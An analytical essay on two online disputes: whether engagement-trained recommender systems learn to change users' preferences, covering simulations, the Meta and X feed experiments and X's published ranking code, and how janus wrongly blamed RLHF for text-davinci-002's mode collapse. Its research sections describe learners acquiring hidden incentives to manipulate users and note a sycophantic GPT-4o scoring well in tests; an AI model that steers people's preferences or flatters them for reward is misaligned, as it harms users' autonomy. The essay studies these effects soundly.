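Forum threads record who made a claim, who objected, what the objector knew and whether anybody changed their mind. Two arguments on LessWrong and the EA Forum depended on facts that practitioners could have supplied. One was about the claim that social media algorithms learn to change their users. The other began when a researcher blamed a language model's odd behaviour on a training method that OpenAI had not used on that model.

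### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the claim about social media in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He writes that for an algorithm designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," not to learn what each user likes, as most people would expect. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. In his account, the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, and he invites readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

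An invented example shows why predictability could bring clicks. Suppose a moderate clicks on half of all political articles, whichever side they come from, while a partisan clicks on 80% of articles from one side and 10% from the other. If a feed showed both sides equally, the partisan would click less often than the moderate, 45% of the time against 50%. But if the feed learned which side the partisan prefers and showed only that side, the partisan would click 80% of the time, while the moderate would still click 50% of the time whichever side it showed. Turning moderates into partisans would therefore increase clicks. Predictability alone isn't enough, though, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable.

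Russell's passage contains all four premises of a risk argument, but part of the training premise is easy to miss. The company has to train the algorithm for clicks, and the training also has to credit earlier items for later clicks from users those items have changed, because otherwise it doesn't favour changing anyone.

### How far ahead the algorithm looks

Suppose a feed can show a user either item A or item B on each of two visits. The user clicks on A with probability 0.6 every time. The user clicks on B with probability 0.5 the first time they see it and 0.8 the second time.

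A learner that counts only the next click picks A, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. A learner that counts both visits picks B, because showing B twice gives 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 expected clicks, while showing A twice gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and showing one of each gives 1.1. It accepts fewer expected clicks now for a user who will click more later. The two learners could have the same data and target and differ only in their planning horizon, the number of future steps that training counts.

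The horizon doesn't have to be long. Learners that plan usually discount later rewards. If a click on the second visit is worth *d* times a click on the first, B has the higher total when 0.5 + 0.8*d* is more than 0.6 + 0.6*d*, which is true whenever *d* is above 0.5.

The arithmetic would be the same whether B were a conspiracy channel or the first lesson of a Spanish course, which is dull until the user has learned a little. A one-step learner can also do damage. If posts that provoke outrage get clicks with probability 0.65 straight away, it will show them on every visit, and users may grow angrier, although the training never gave it credit for making them angry. People often treat this worry and Russell's as the same, but the remedies differ, because a shorter planning horizon would stop a feed from choosing B but would do nothing about the outrage.

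### The argument on the EA Forum

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon had made a broader case against feeds in a 2019 EA Forum post, arguing that making recommender systems serve their users' values was one of the best causes a person could work on. They opened with quotations, including one from Chamath Palihapitiya, Facebook's former vice president of user growth, who said that "dopamine-driven feedback loops" were destroying how society works. They called the software "extremely addictive" and said its side effects included harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization.

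Palihapitiya knew from the inside what Facebook measured and tried to increase, but his remark is about the state of society, and a job in user growth gives no special knowledge of that.

Rohin Shah objected in a comment, and on October 18, 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added an update. They now called the evidence for concrete harms from recommender systems "quite weak and speculative" and said their main argument did not strongly depend on the paragraph about harms. Their own scores for how urgent each cause was support that claim. They had given the direct problem of bad recommenders 20 to 23 points, and the help such work might give in aligning much more powerful AI 23 to 26, where higher means more urgent.

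The update did not change a related number. Vendrov and Nixon had estimated that people spend 100 million person-years each year on feeds and similar services, and guessed that better-aligned systems would make that time at least 1% better. That comes to a million years of healthy life lost annually. They called the 1% conservative and cited no measurement for it. Vendrov warned in the post of having very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

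Shah went further in a separate post about the most widely read arguments against recommender systems. He wrote that many of the supposed problems seemed to predate recommenders. He also doubted that work on feeds would teach much about aligning advanced AI, because the difficulty of alignment comes from systems that deliberately make plans in new situations, which recommender systems don't do. If he is right about this, Russell's claim fails too, at least for the feeds of the time.

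Much of the post dealt with an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist and the industry's best-known critic. The interviewer suggested WhatsApp as a control group. It has no advertisements or recommender, yet people also blame it for terrible things, so perhaps recommenders are not the cause. Harris replied, in Shah's summary, that WhatsApp was indeed terrible and was causing mass lynchings, as if this supported his own case. Shah thought Harris did better when asked why other countries were not polarizing like the United States. Harris answered that feeds amplify whatever polarization a country already has. Shah didn't find this especially convincing, but thought it at least answered the question.

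Harris also took changes by technology companies as proof that the critics were right. Shah pointed out that the companies might equally have changed because the critics had got the public to yell at them. Companies under that much pressure would be about as likely to make a change whether or not their products were harmful, so the change is little evidence of harm.

Shah claimed no special knowledge of recommenders. He said "who knows if there's a major problem with recommender systems or not", and called his own alternative theories anecdote and armchair speculation. He also refused to defer to people who had studied the subject, because as far as he could tell they had all come to it through the bad arguments. That seems a little hasty, since people can enter a field for poor reasons and then learn something there, though Shah did say he would engage with any arguments they gave him.

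One reader of Shah's post had written two LessWrong posts critical of social media. This reader admitted to having heard Harris and read similar sources without ever looking for studies or data behind them, and thanked Shah for the prompt to reconsider. This reader, like Vendrov and Nixon, became less confident because somebody asked what the evidence was. No insider was involved, and nobody had yet supplied a fact about how a feed works.

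### A question about evidence, and a paper from Facebook

Zach Groff asked for such facts in a question on the EA Forum in 2021. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described, but was surprised by the claim that existing ones already did. He reasoned that changing people is hard, so any gain from making users more predictable would be lost in noise, and would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. He also distinguished changing someone's preferences from telling them something new. A viewer who discovers a YouTube channel through a feed and then watches all of it may have wanted that kind of video all along.

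The noise objection depends on scale. In the example with items A and B, a company that compared users who see A twice with users who see B twice would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.1 clicks. If the real difference were a hundred times smaller, it would need ten thousand times as many people, or about 7 million in each group, which a large platform has. But someone has to suspect B before running that comparison. An algorithm that had to find which of the thousands of items a user had seen caused a later click would have a much harder job, and Groff's doubt seems reasonable there.

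The most useful reply cited a 2018 paper in which Facebook researchers described using deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. They used a deep Q-network, which estimates the total reward that will follow an action over time. A bandit algorithm, the simpler alternative, learns only which action gives the highest immediate reward. The person who found the paper took the choice as a sign of at least some short-term planning and became quite a bit more concerned about the effect of recommenders on preferences. The same reply noted that the paper's analysis of its experiments was not detailed enough to show whether a bandit would have done just as well.

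This was the first evidence in the discussion from people who had built such a system, and it supported the worried side. It showed that a large social media company had at least experimented with the kind of learner that Russell's argument requires. It is weaker evidence that the learner changed anyone's politics, because notifications give a company an ordinary reason to plan ahead. People who get too many start to ignore them, and a learner that counts only the next click will send too many.

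Another reply argued that news organizations change what people want, so a feed that leads people to them must do so too. Groff answered that the evidence for this was mostly anecdotes, and that a news channel works through long exposure, which a feed would need many separate recommendations to produce. Another participant proposed a thought experiment to isolate Russell's claim, asking whether training would still produce a feed that shows extreme content if such content did not make people more predictable. The participant guessed that it would, since extreme content gets clicks in the short term anyway. If that guess is correct, feeds may promote extremes as Russell says, but for a different reason than the one he gives.

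### An engineer's account

A writer on LessWrong claimed that social media companies had successfully deployed and protected "black box recommendation algorithms" despite massive harm to society. An engineer who had worked on music recommendation at a large technology company replied that these systems are "very much not black boxes to the people building them".

The engineer's recommender used a great many carefully made input signals, covering every obvious clue the team could think of about whether someone would engage with a song. These went into a small neural network of a fairly old type. It made several predictions, each about a different aspect of engagement, and data scientists had worked out a formula to combine them. The team adjusted the system constantly and A/B tested every change on a huge number of users. A 0.5% increase in a secondary metric that tracked the company's main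 one counted as a major win.

According to the engineer, the company also thought about social consequences. It maximized account retention rather than total engagement, and found that beyond a certain point extra engagement added very little to retention. It sorted content into categories and avoided encouraging some, though users could still find them if they looked. It promoted other categories that correlated with users' own reports of long-term happiness with the site. The engineer added that not all social media companies were acting like this.

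The engineer's reply is a credible correction of the phrase "black box". It is specific, it comes from someone who did the work, and it concerns things an engineer can be trusted to know under Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The only element the engineer called hard to predict was "the social side effects of maximizing engagement". The original complaint was mostly about those side effects, so the reply did not refute it.

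The engineer had inside knowledge only of music. For video, the engineer had only an impression of what the company's main recommender used. Song recommendations are unlikely to radicalize anyone, and the engineer admitted that content the company did not want to encourage was less of an issue in music.

The account weakens Russell's claim in one respect and supports it in another. A network that predicts how a user will respond to the current item is a one-step learner, which counts against the idea that the algorithm plans to change people. But a retention target depends on what users do months later. A company might test two versions of a ranker on real users over two visits, one that happens to show item A and another that happens to show item B. Users average 1.2 clicks with the first version and 1.3 with the second, so the engineers release the second. The company has then selected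 the feed that changes its users, even though neither version plans or predicts anything beyond the next click.

So a version of Russell's mechanism could operate through the company's tests even if it doesn't operate in the algorithm. It would be weaker than the one he describes, because engineers compare a handful of versions, while an algorithm could search through millions of sequences. Engineers can also notice what they are choosing, if they look. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did better in its tests in much the same way.

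### "Is that still the case?"

Another reader asked whether the description was still accurate, because they thought YouTube's recommender might now be a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The engineer could only say that they had left a couple of years earlier, when transformers were starting to appear in parts of the system that handled text, such as search.

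Part of the answer for other companies became public in 2026. On January 20, X, formerly Twitter, published code for its "For You" feed. X (2026) writes in the accompanying notes that it removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. A transformer adapted from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, uses a user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict what the user will do with each new post. According to Software Engineering Daily (2026), LinkedIn similarly rebuilt its feed to predict what a user will want next, much as a language model predicts the next word.

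So X, at least, no longer uses the careful input signals that the engineer described. How it scores posts has barely changed. X's transformer predicts the probability of 15 actions, including liking, replying, sharing, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, as in Facebook's 2018 formula, and X gives negative weights to actions such as blocking.

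The code is also evidence about the planning horizon of X's ranker. Each post's score depends on what the user will probably do with that post, and the formula has no term for what the user will do next week. The closest term is the predicted chance that the user will follow the author. On this evidence, the ranker is a one-step learner, and a larger neural network improves its predictions without extending its horizon. A long horizon could still enter through the way X's staff choose the weights.

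Outsiders could check less of this than X's announcement suggested. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, found no weight values, training data or trained model in the January release. The release also lacked the code for advertisements, which Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised. *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026) adds that X had published the weights in 2023, when a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, but now withheld them "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, told Engadget that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model the code needs.

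The release still produced much confident advice. One post with more than 350,000 views told people that X would "reward people who conversate". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released. People attached their existing theories to real inside information, and the theories spread further than they would have without it.

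Thickstun also thought that X's own engineers were losing their understanding of the feed's decisions as neural networks replaced hand-written rules. If so, the music engineer's main point, that builders can see how their recommenders work, has aged worse than the rest of the comment. Thickstun doesn't work at X and was reasoning from the design. The inference is still sensible, because engineers who chose each input by hand know what the inputs are for, but nobody chose what a transformer learns from a user's past clicks.

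Criticism of the January release also became outdated. In May, X added code for placing advertisements and a small trained model that outsiders could run. On August 13, it added the working weights and the code that filters posts, according to Antipov (2026). The headline of that Russian article, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, says that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. By December the ratio seems to have been about 28, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. The thread is a weak source, but anyone can check the figure against the code. Mick also found that one switch in the ranking code was still not public, so readers could not tell whether a new penalty for posts that fish for replies was in force.

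According to Mick, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December, while a like counted for 0.708. At the December values, a 5% chance of a like adds 0.035 points to a post's score, and a 1 in 2,000 chance that the user will mark it "not interested" subtracts 0.028. The first two increases are exactly 10% each, and the last is 5%. These round steps suggest that somebody at the company, or a script they wrote, is adjusting the weight and observing the effect. That fits the music engineer's description of a system that people tweak all the time, even though the architecture described in the same comment is obsolete.

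The reader's question about YouTube remains open, because X's code can't show what another company runs. But this evidence suggests that some parts of an engineer's testimony stay accurate longer than others. A description of the network's design may be out of date within a couple of years, and a particular weight within weeks. The practice of predicting several kinds of engagement, adding up the predictions and testing every change has lasted since at least 2018.

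### A model with a favourite random number

The second dispute concerned a language model. In 2022 OpenAI sold software developers access to several models through its API. One, davinci, had been trained only to predict the next word of a text, while another, text-davinci-002, had been trained further to follow instructions.

In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, based on work done at the AI safety company Conjecture. It described odd behaviour in the language model text-davinci-002. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, the davinci model gave most numbers similar probabilities, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When text-davinci-002 was asked "are bugs real?", its answer was almost always that there was no one answer to this question, and it often put more than 99% of its probability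 on a single next word.

To test whether the model had simply become less random, janus raised the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the model soon produced incoherent text. When janus changed a few words in the middle of an answer, the model usually worked them in and then returned to nearly the same ending. janus called the whole pattern mode collapse, a term from earlier research on image generators.

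The post's original title ended with the words "due to RLHF". In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to raise its predicted score. This explanation was plausible because training for a score favours whatever scores highest, whereas a model trained only to predict text does best by spreading its probability when a text could continue in many ways. There was also a precedent at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had worked there, told janus about a model that staff had accidentally overtrained to write positive text, so that every story it continued ended up at a wedding party.

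On November 19 janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which reports that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus could not remember exactly how the idea had become an unquestioned assumption, and apologized for helping to spread it. The original post's observations still held, but it had attributed them to the wrong cause. janus was most surprised that nobody had objected during months of conversations about the model with dozens of people. The original post thanks people at Anthropic and OpenAI for useful discussions, and janus thought that a lack of contradiction from people who seemed well informed might have been taken as confirmation.

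### What silence is worth

The strength of that confirmation depends on how likely each person was to speak up. Suppose janus talked with 24 people, each of whom would have corrected an error with probability 0.2. If there was an error, the chance that all 24 would stay silent is 0.8^24, or about 0.005. If there was no error, all 24 were certain to stay silent about one. The likelihood ratio in favour of the RLHF explanation is then about 200, so someone who began at even odds should end up more than 99% sure of it.

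If each person would instead have corrected the error with probability 0.01, the chance of 24 silences becomes 0.99 to the power of 24, or 0.79. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.3, and someone who began at even odds should end up 56% sure. Janus could not tell from the conversations which of the two situations applied.

The lower figure is closer to the truth. Most of the contacts probably believed the same thing, since the update describes the assumption as being all over Twitter and LessWrong. Only those who knew it was wrong could have corrected it. If only three of the 24 knew, and each would have spoken with probability 0.2, silence still has a probability of 0.51 and a likelihood ratio of about 2. Those who knew may also have had to keep quiet about unpublished methods, or may have thought the difference too small to mention.

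A reasonable suspicion that people wouldn't speak up removes most of the evidence their silence seemed to provide. Someone who gives equal chances to 0.2 and 0.01 should put the probability of silence, given an error, at the average of 0.005 and 0.79, or about 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, and further silent contacts would raise it only slowly.

Janus would have done better to ask the engineer directly whether OpenAI trained this model with RLHF. An engineer who doesn't correct the phrase "due to RLHF" in a conversation about random numbers may not have been paying attention to it. Asked directly, the engineer would have had to say yes, say no or decline to answer, and even declining would have been a reason to look further.

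### The footnote and the index

All or most of the correct answer had been public since January 2022. The main text of OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) names RLHF as the core technique behind the InstructGPT models and announces that they are now the default models on the API. A footnote explains that the API versions were updated ones, made with the same human feedback data and "a similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to describe in a forthcoming publication. janus found the footnote only on the day of the update.

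A reader who read only the main text of that page would have formed a false belief about the product. Collins and Evans see this danger in primary source knowledge, although here the small print on the page contained the specialist knowledge that readers lacked.

Later in 2022 OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers that named the method FeedME. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to imitate both human-written texts and model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* cites the index and describes this difference correctly. Scale had supplied some of the people who wrote and rated OpenAI's training examples, so its staff had more reason than most to check how the models were trained.

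The difference between the two methods matters for janus's theory. In RLHF a model repeatedly produces text, gets a score, and changes, so a small quirk that scores well can grow stronger each round. In FeedME the model copies a fixed collection of highly rated outputs. Under janus's update, a commenter reported asking Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, which models had produced those outputs. Leike answered that it was a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models. The commenter saw that if some of the earlier models had been through RLHF and had the same habits, RLHF would have shaped those habits and the fine-tuning would only have copied them, making janus's original explanation partly right. Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models, so outsiders couldn't check this.

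### Comparing the training methods

The index let researchers test the RLHF explanation properly. In March 2023, a follow-up from Conjecture compared the base model, the fine-tuned text-davinci-002, and the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. It measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words and low when it puts most of it on one.

The preference for 97 did not appear in the RLHF model. Across four prompts that asked for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The researchers also repeated one of janus's stranger examples, a story in which the narrator kept walking out on a conversation about an AI's legal rights. The older davinci, which had no instruction training, ended six of ten attempts in much the same way. The researchers concluded that people had generalized too far from one model. They added that RLHF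 should cause less collapse than ordinary fine-tuning because it normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

These researchers knew about the training method but at first used the wrong base model, davinci, for comparison. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both newer models on code-davinci-002. The researchers thanked them, added the right model and marked one of their results as weaker than they had hoped. This is a small example of what Collins and Evans's account would predict, in which a person fixes the error that somebody has named but keeps a related one. This time the second correction came quickly because the commenters could point to a public document.

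A more serious objection came from a commenter with long experience of writing poetry with these models, who found text-davinci-003 far more repetitive than text-davinci-002. It wrote only cheerful rhyming verse, whatever the instructions, and the commenter thought the difference so plain that the graphs had to be missing something. The commenter suggested an analogy with a chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent, who may have many good moves at each turn, all leading to victory. A model could likewise choose freely among words at every step and still end every story at a wedding party, and measuring only the next word would not show this.

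The researchers agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure. They had tried comparing the meanings of whole answers, but gave up when their tool reported large distances between similar texts. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report came out soon after they had finished writing, and they added that it showed RLHF making that model's probabilities less well calibrated, which supports janus. It seems most likely that both kinds of training narrow a model's output in different ways, and that janus saw a real effect but gave the wrong cause for the model in question. The commenter's practised skill at noticing sameness in poems, like the OpenAI testers' skill at noticing flattery, deserves more weight than a graph of next-word entropy.

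### A correction that people had to keep repeating

janus put a notice at the top of the original post and changed the title, but left the rest as it was and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever they saw RLHF. The correction travelled less well than the claim. On LessWrong a later writer cited janus's work as evidence that RLHF changes how models see the world, and a commenter had to explain again that the post was about a model with a different kind of training. The writer replied that the same post also describes collapse in models that did have RLHF. That is true, since the wedding parties are in it, but those examples are a few anecdotes about overtrained models, and the detailed experiments all concern text-davinci-002.

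In another discussion, a commenter explained the difference between the two models "for those who don't know it" and said the term RLHF was becoming confusing because some people used it narrowly. If the term is used loosely to mean any training on human ratings, janus's first title was hardly wrong. Readers who use it that way have no reason to notice the correction, and those who use it strictly may not realize that others don't.

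In February 2025, more than two years after the update, the same discovery started a new argument on LessWrong, in a post titled *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which includes FeedME.) The poster had thought that OpenAI, whatever its other faults, generally told the truth about its research, but now considered this a definitive case of lying. A commenter linked to janus's update and disagreed, saying that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that a reader who was not very careful could easily get the wrong idea. The commenter added that the organization had done little to clear up the confusion, although individual researchers had. The poster asked whether anyone could name a single person who had avoided the mistake between January and October 2022.

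The footnote is decent evidence that OpenAI didn't deliberately lie, because a company that wanted to hide the change of method would have had little reason to mention it, but it does little to show that OpenAI tried to be understood. The author's question deserves more weight than the accusation. If nearly every interested reader misunderstood the page for ten months, some people at the company must have noticed, and their public silence misled outsiders just as the silence of janus's contacts did.

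## Experiments on whether engagement ranking changes people

Russell's claim that feed algorithms learn to change their users contains two hypotheses that need different evidence. The exposure hypothesis is that a feed ranked for engagement changes people's attitudes, regardless of why it shows particular posts. The selection hypothesis is that training produces that feed because changing people brings more engagement later. The first could be true without the second if, for example, outrage posts make users angrier but rank highly only because they get immediate clicks.

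Nearly all field experiments work like a company's A/B tests, except that they measure attitudes. They test whether exposure to a ranking system changes people. They reveal little about whether training selected for that change, because both groups see a finished product and their answers can't show why training produced it. A positive result therefore supports only the exposure hypothesis, but a convincing null result would count against both, since training can't select for an effect that doesn't exist.

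### A counterfactual test

Researchers could actually run the EA Forum's thought experiment about whether extreme content would still rank highest if it did not make people more predictable. They would train a recommender on users whose later clicks depend on what it has shown them, then train the same recommender on otherwise identical users whose later clicks are unaffected by what they see. If extreme content ranks highest both times, any change in the users is a side effect. If it ranks highest only when users can change, training selected it because it changes them.

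The invented item B, which users click more often the second time, would fail this test. If its click probability is held at the initial 0.5, a learner that counts both visits goes back to item A, which has a click probability of 0.6. Outrage posts would still rank highest because they get their clicks from the start.

A company can't keep its users from changing, but it could approximate the original test by ending a long A/B test with a few weeks in which both groups get the same feed. Any difference in clicks during those weeks would come from what the earlier feeds did to people, including which people they drove away. If the winning version would have lost without those extra clicks, it won because it changed users. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't decide which version wins, but they can run the original test on simulated users.

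### A recommender that plans ahead

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes one such simulation, which Russell helped to build. Each artificial user's taste is a direction on a circle, as is each item of content, and engagement is higher the more closely the two line up. At every step the recommender offers a mix of items, the user picks one, and the user's taste may then move. Users expect to see more of whatever dominates the current feed, and they drift towards tastes that would make the feed they expect more enjoyable.

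The researchers also made users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle. Suppose two items are equally common, but one matches the user's taste perfectly and the other is at right angles to it. Under their formula, a user at 80 degrees picks the match 73% of the time, and a user at 270 degrees picks it 98% of the time. A recommender therefore gains by moving people towards 270 degrees. The simulation thus assumes Russell's point about predictable users.

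Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximize long-term engagement. All the users' tastes started near 130 degrees. The researchers scored the items users picked against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
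|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step version by driving users' tastes to a single region. The items users ended up choosing had about zero value when judged by their original tastes. The one-step recommender pushed users' tastes in the same direction but less far, so a short planning horizon reduced the change without preventing it.

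For the third recommender, Carroll and colleagues added the other two scores to the training target. This worked, but engagement was 30% lower than the planner's. They call the loss slight, but a company might disagree, especially since engagement was also lower than the one-step recommender's.

These numbers show that a planner will exploit the fact that people can change when doing so increases engagement. They don't show that it increases engagement on a real platform, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a planner would act on the incentive. They compared planning horizons rather than running the counterfactual test, which would require making users equally consistent all around the circle and retraining the planner.

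### Selection without planning

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how a learner that counts only the next click can still learn to change people. Its short horizon should prevent this, because it gets no credit for changing anyone. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't, and revealed if the learner would act on it with enough training.

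One test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Always cooperating scores 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. But a learner trained only on the current round should defect, because defecting always scores higher in that round, and ordinary learners almost always defected.

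Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune machine-learning systems. It trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even when the replacement happened after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is already getting the benefit and outscores the defectors. The procedure therefore copies it, even though no part of the system looks ahead.

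The failure sometimes occurred even without a population. In three runs out of five, a simple learner that estimated the value of each move from the current round alone kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Its moves came in streaks, so cooperation tended to coincide with the rewards of earlier cooperation, and its value estimate for cooperating wrongly included those rewards.

They also built a toy news recommender. Showing a user an article raises that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who don't care for the top article visit less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also moved faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, it had changed its audience more than an ordinarily trained recommender had at the same accuracy. Part of the change came from users leaving. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted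 of a single type of user, whose clicks are easy to predict even if the recommender hasn't changed anyone's interests.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the next learner to arrive benefited from whatever the previous one had done to its users. This resembles the counterfactual test, since users can still change but the learner that changes them gains nothing. Rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level in the simple tests, but it did not work well in the news simulation, which leaves some doubt about how much of the extra drift in that simulation came from selection.

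The copying of winners is the part relevant to real feeds. A company also does this, but more slowly, when it launches whichever version retains more users.

### What the simulated people are like

Both simulations make their simulated users easy to influence. In Krueger's, seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, so users never get bored with a subject. Carroll's users have to choose something from every feed and cannot close the app. Their tastes respond to what they expect to see, not to arguments or events. Carroll and colleagues expect real people to be more complicated.

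Carroll and colleagues hope that companies will use click records to model how users change, then test new recommenders on that model before releasing them. In their trial, the model ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the worst one, the unpenalized planner. Its predicted total across the three scores was 8.91, while the true total was 6.33.

Engagement ranking could also harm people whose tastes never change, and surveys of political attitudes would not detect that harm. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each user as having an impulsive self that sometimes reaches for the next item automatically and a thoughtful self that decides the rest of the time. Suppose the thoughtful self wants ten items on average. If the impulsive self takes over after an item with probability *p*, the user goes on to consume *p*/(1 −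 *p*) unwanted items on average. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the average session from 11 items to 19, and all the extra items are unwanted. If each wanted item is worth a net gain of 1 and each unwanted one a loss of 1, the value of a visit falls from 9 to 1. At *p* = 0.95 it is −9, and the thoughtful self stops visiting. A company tracking session length would see it rise steadily until people suddenly quit.

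### The 2020 election experiments

In the best-known field experiments, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let academics alter the feeds of consenting users during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content, more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. The change did not significantly affect their political knowledge, how polarized their views on issues were, or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

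*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that instead reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. Feeds became more civil, with fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, but polarization did not fall. Each of these experiments had more than 20,000 participants, so small samples don't explain the null results.

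Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a stronger objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* During the study, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranked feed, which the comparison group used, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24% after the election.

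If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (0.59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). The real correction could be smaller, because the drop began nearly six weeks into a 13-week study and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. It could also be larger, because election falsehoods may have been surging at the same time.

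The finding about attitudes is less affected. People who left the ranked feed still showed no detectable change. But the ranked feed was unusually clean for more than half the experiment, and leaving the ordinary version might have had a larger effect.

Two of the study's authors, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), agreed in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* that companies have too much power over access to data, but strongly rejected a related charge that researchers had let Meta control how they coded their variables. The critics' *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* again raised the emergency changes, which none of the original publications explicitly mentioned.

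The critics are right on that point. Guess and colleagues had warned that another ranking system might give different results, but their readers couldn't tell that the system had changed partway through the experiment, as Meta's feed engineers knew. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes were made or what effects they had, so nobody outside the company can work out how to correct the results properly.

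The results have also aged. Munger complains in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, after the experiment had ended and two years before the results were published.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Experiments on real feeds generally need the company's cooperation. Tucker and Allen (2025) observe in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that researchers rarely get it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, got around this by using a setting that X offered to everyone. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one and paid them to use it for seven weeks.

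Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Of those switched to the algorithm, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect in either direction. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people supported.

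Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts stay in a user's feed after the algorithm is switched off. If these users had gone back to the chronological feed, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who never switched.

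If this explanation is right, the Meta experiments could not have detected most of what the algorithm had already done, because they only switched it off. But the evidence for an effect comes from the 1,206 participants who had earlier chosen the chronological feed. They may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, though adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the result.

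The experiment supports the exposure claim but leaves the selection claim open. It doesn't show whether the conservative tilt came from training for engagement or from the owner's preferences, although earlier research had found a similar tilt on Twitter before Elon Musk bought it. X's ranking formula offers a possible link to selection, because it gives posts credit for predicted follows, and a new follow has a lasting effect on what that user sees. However, rewarding posts for changing people's feeds is not the same as rewarding them for changing people's opinions.

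### Changing what the feed promotes

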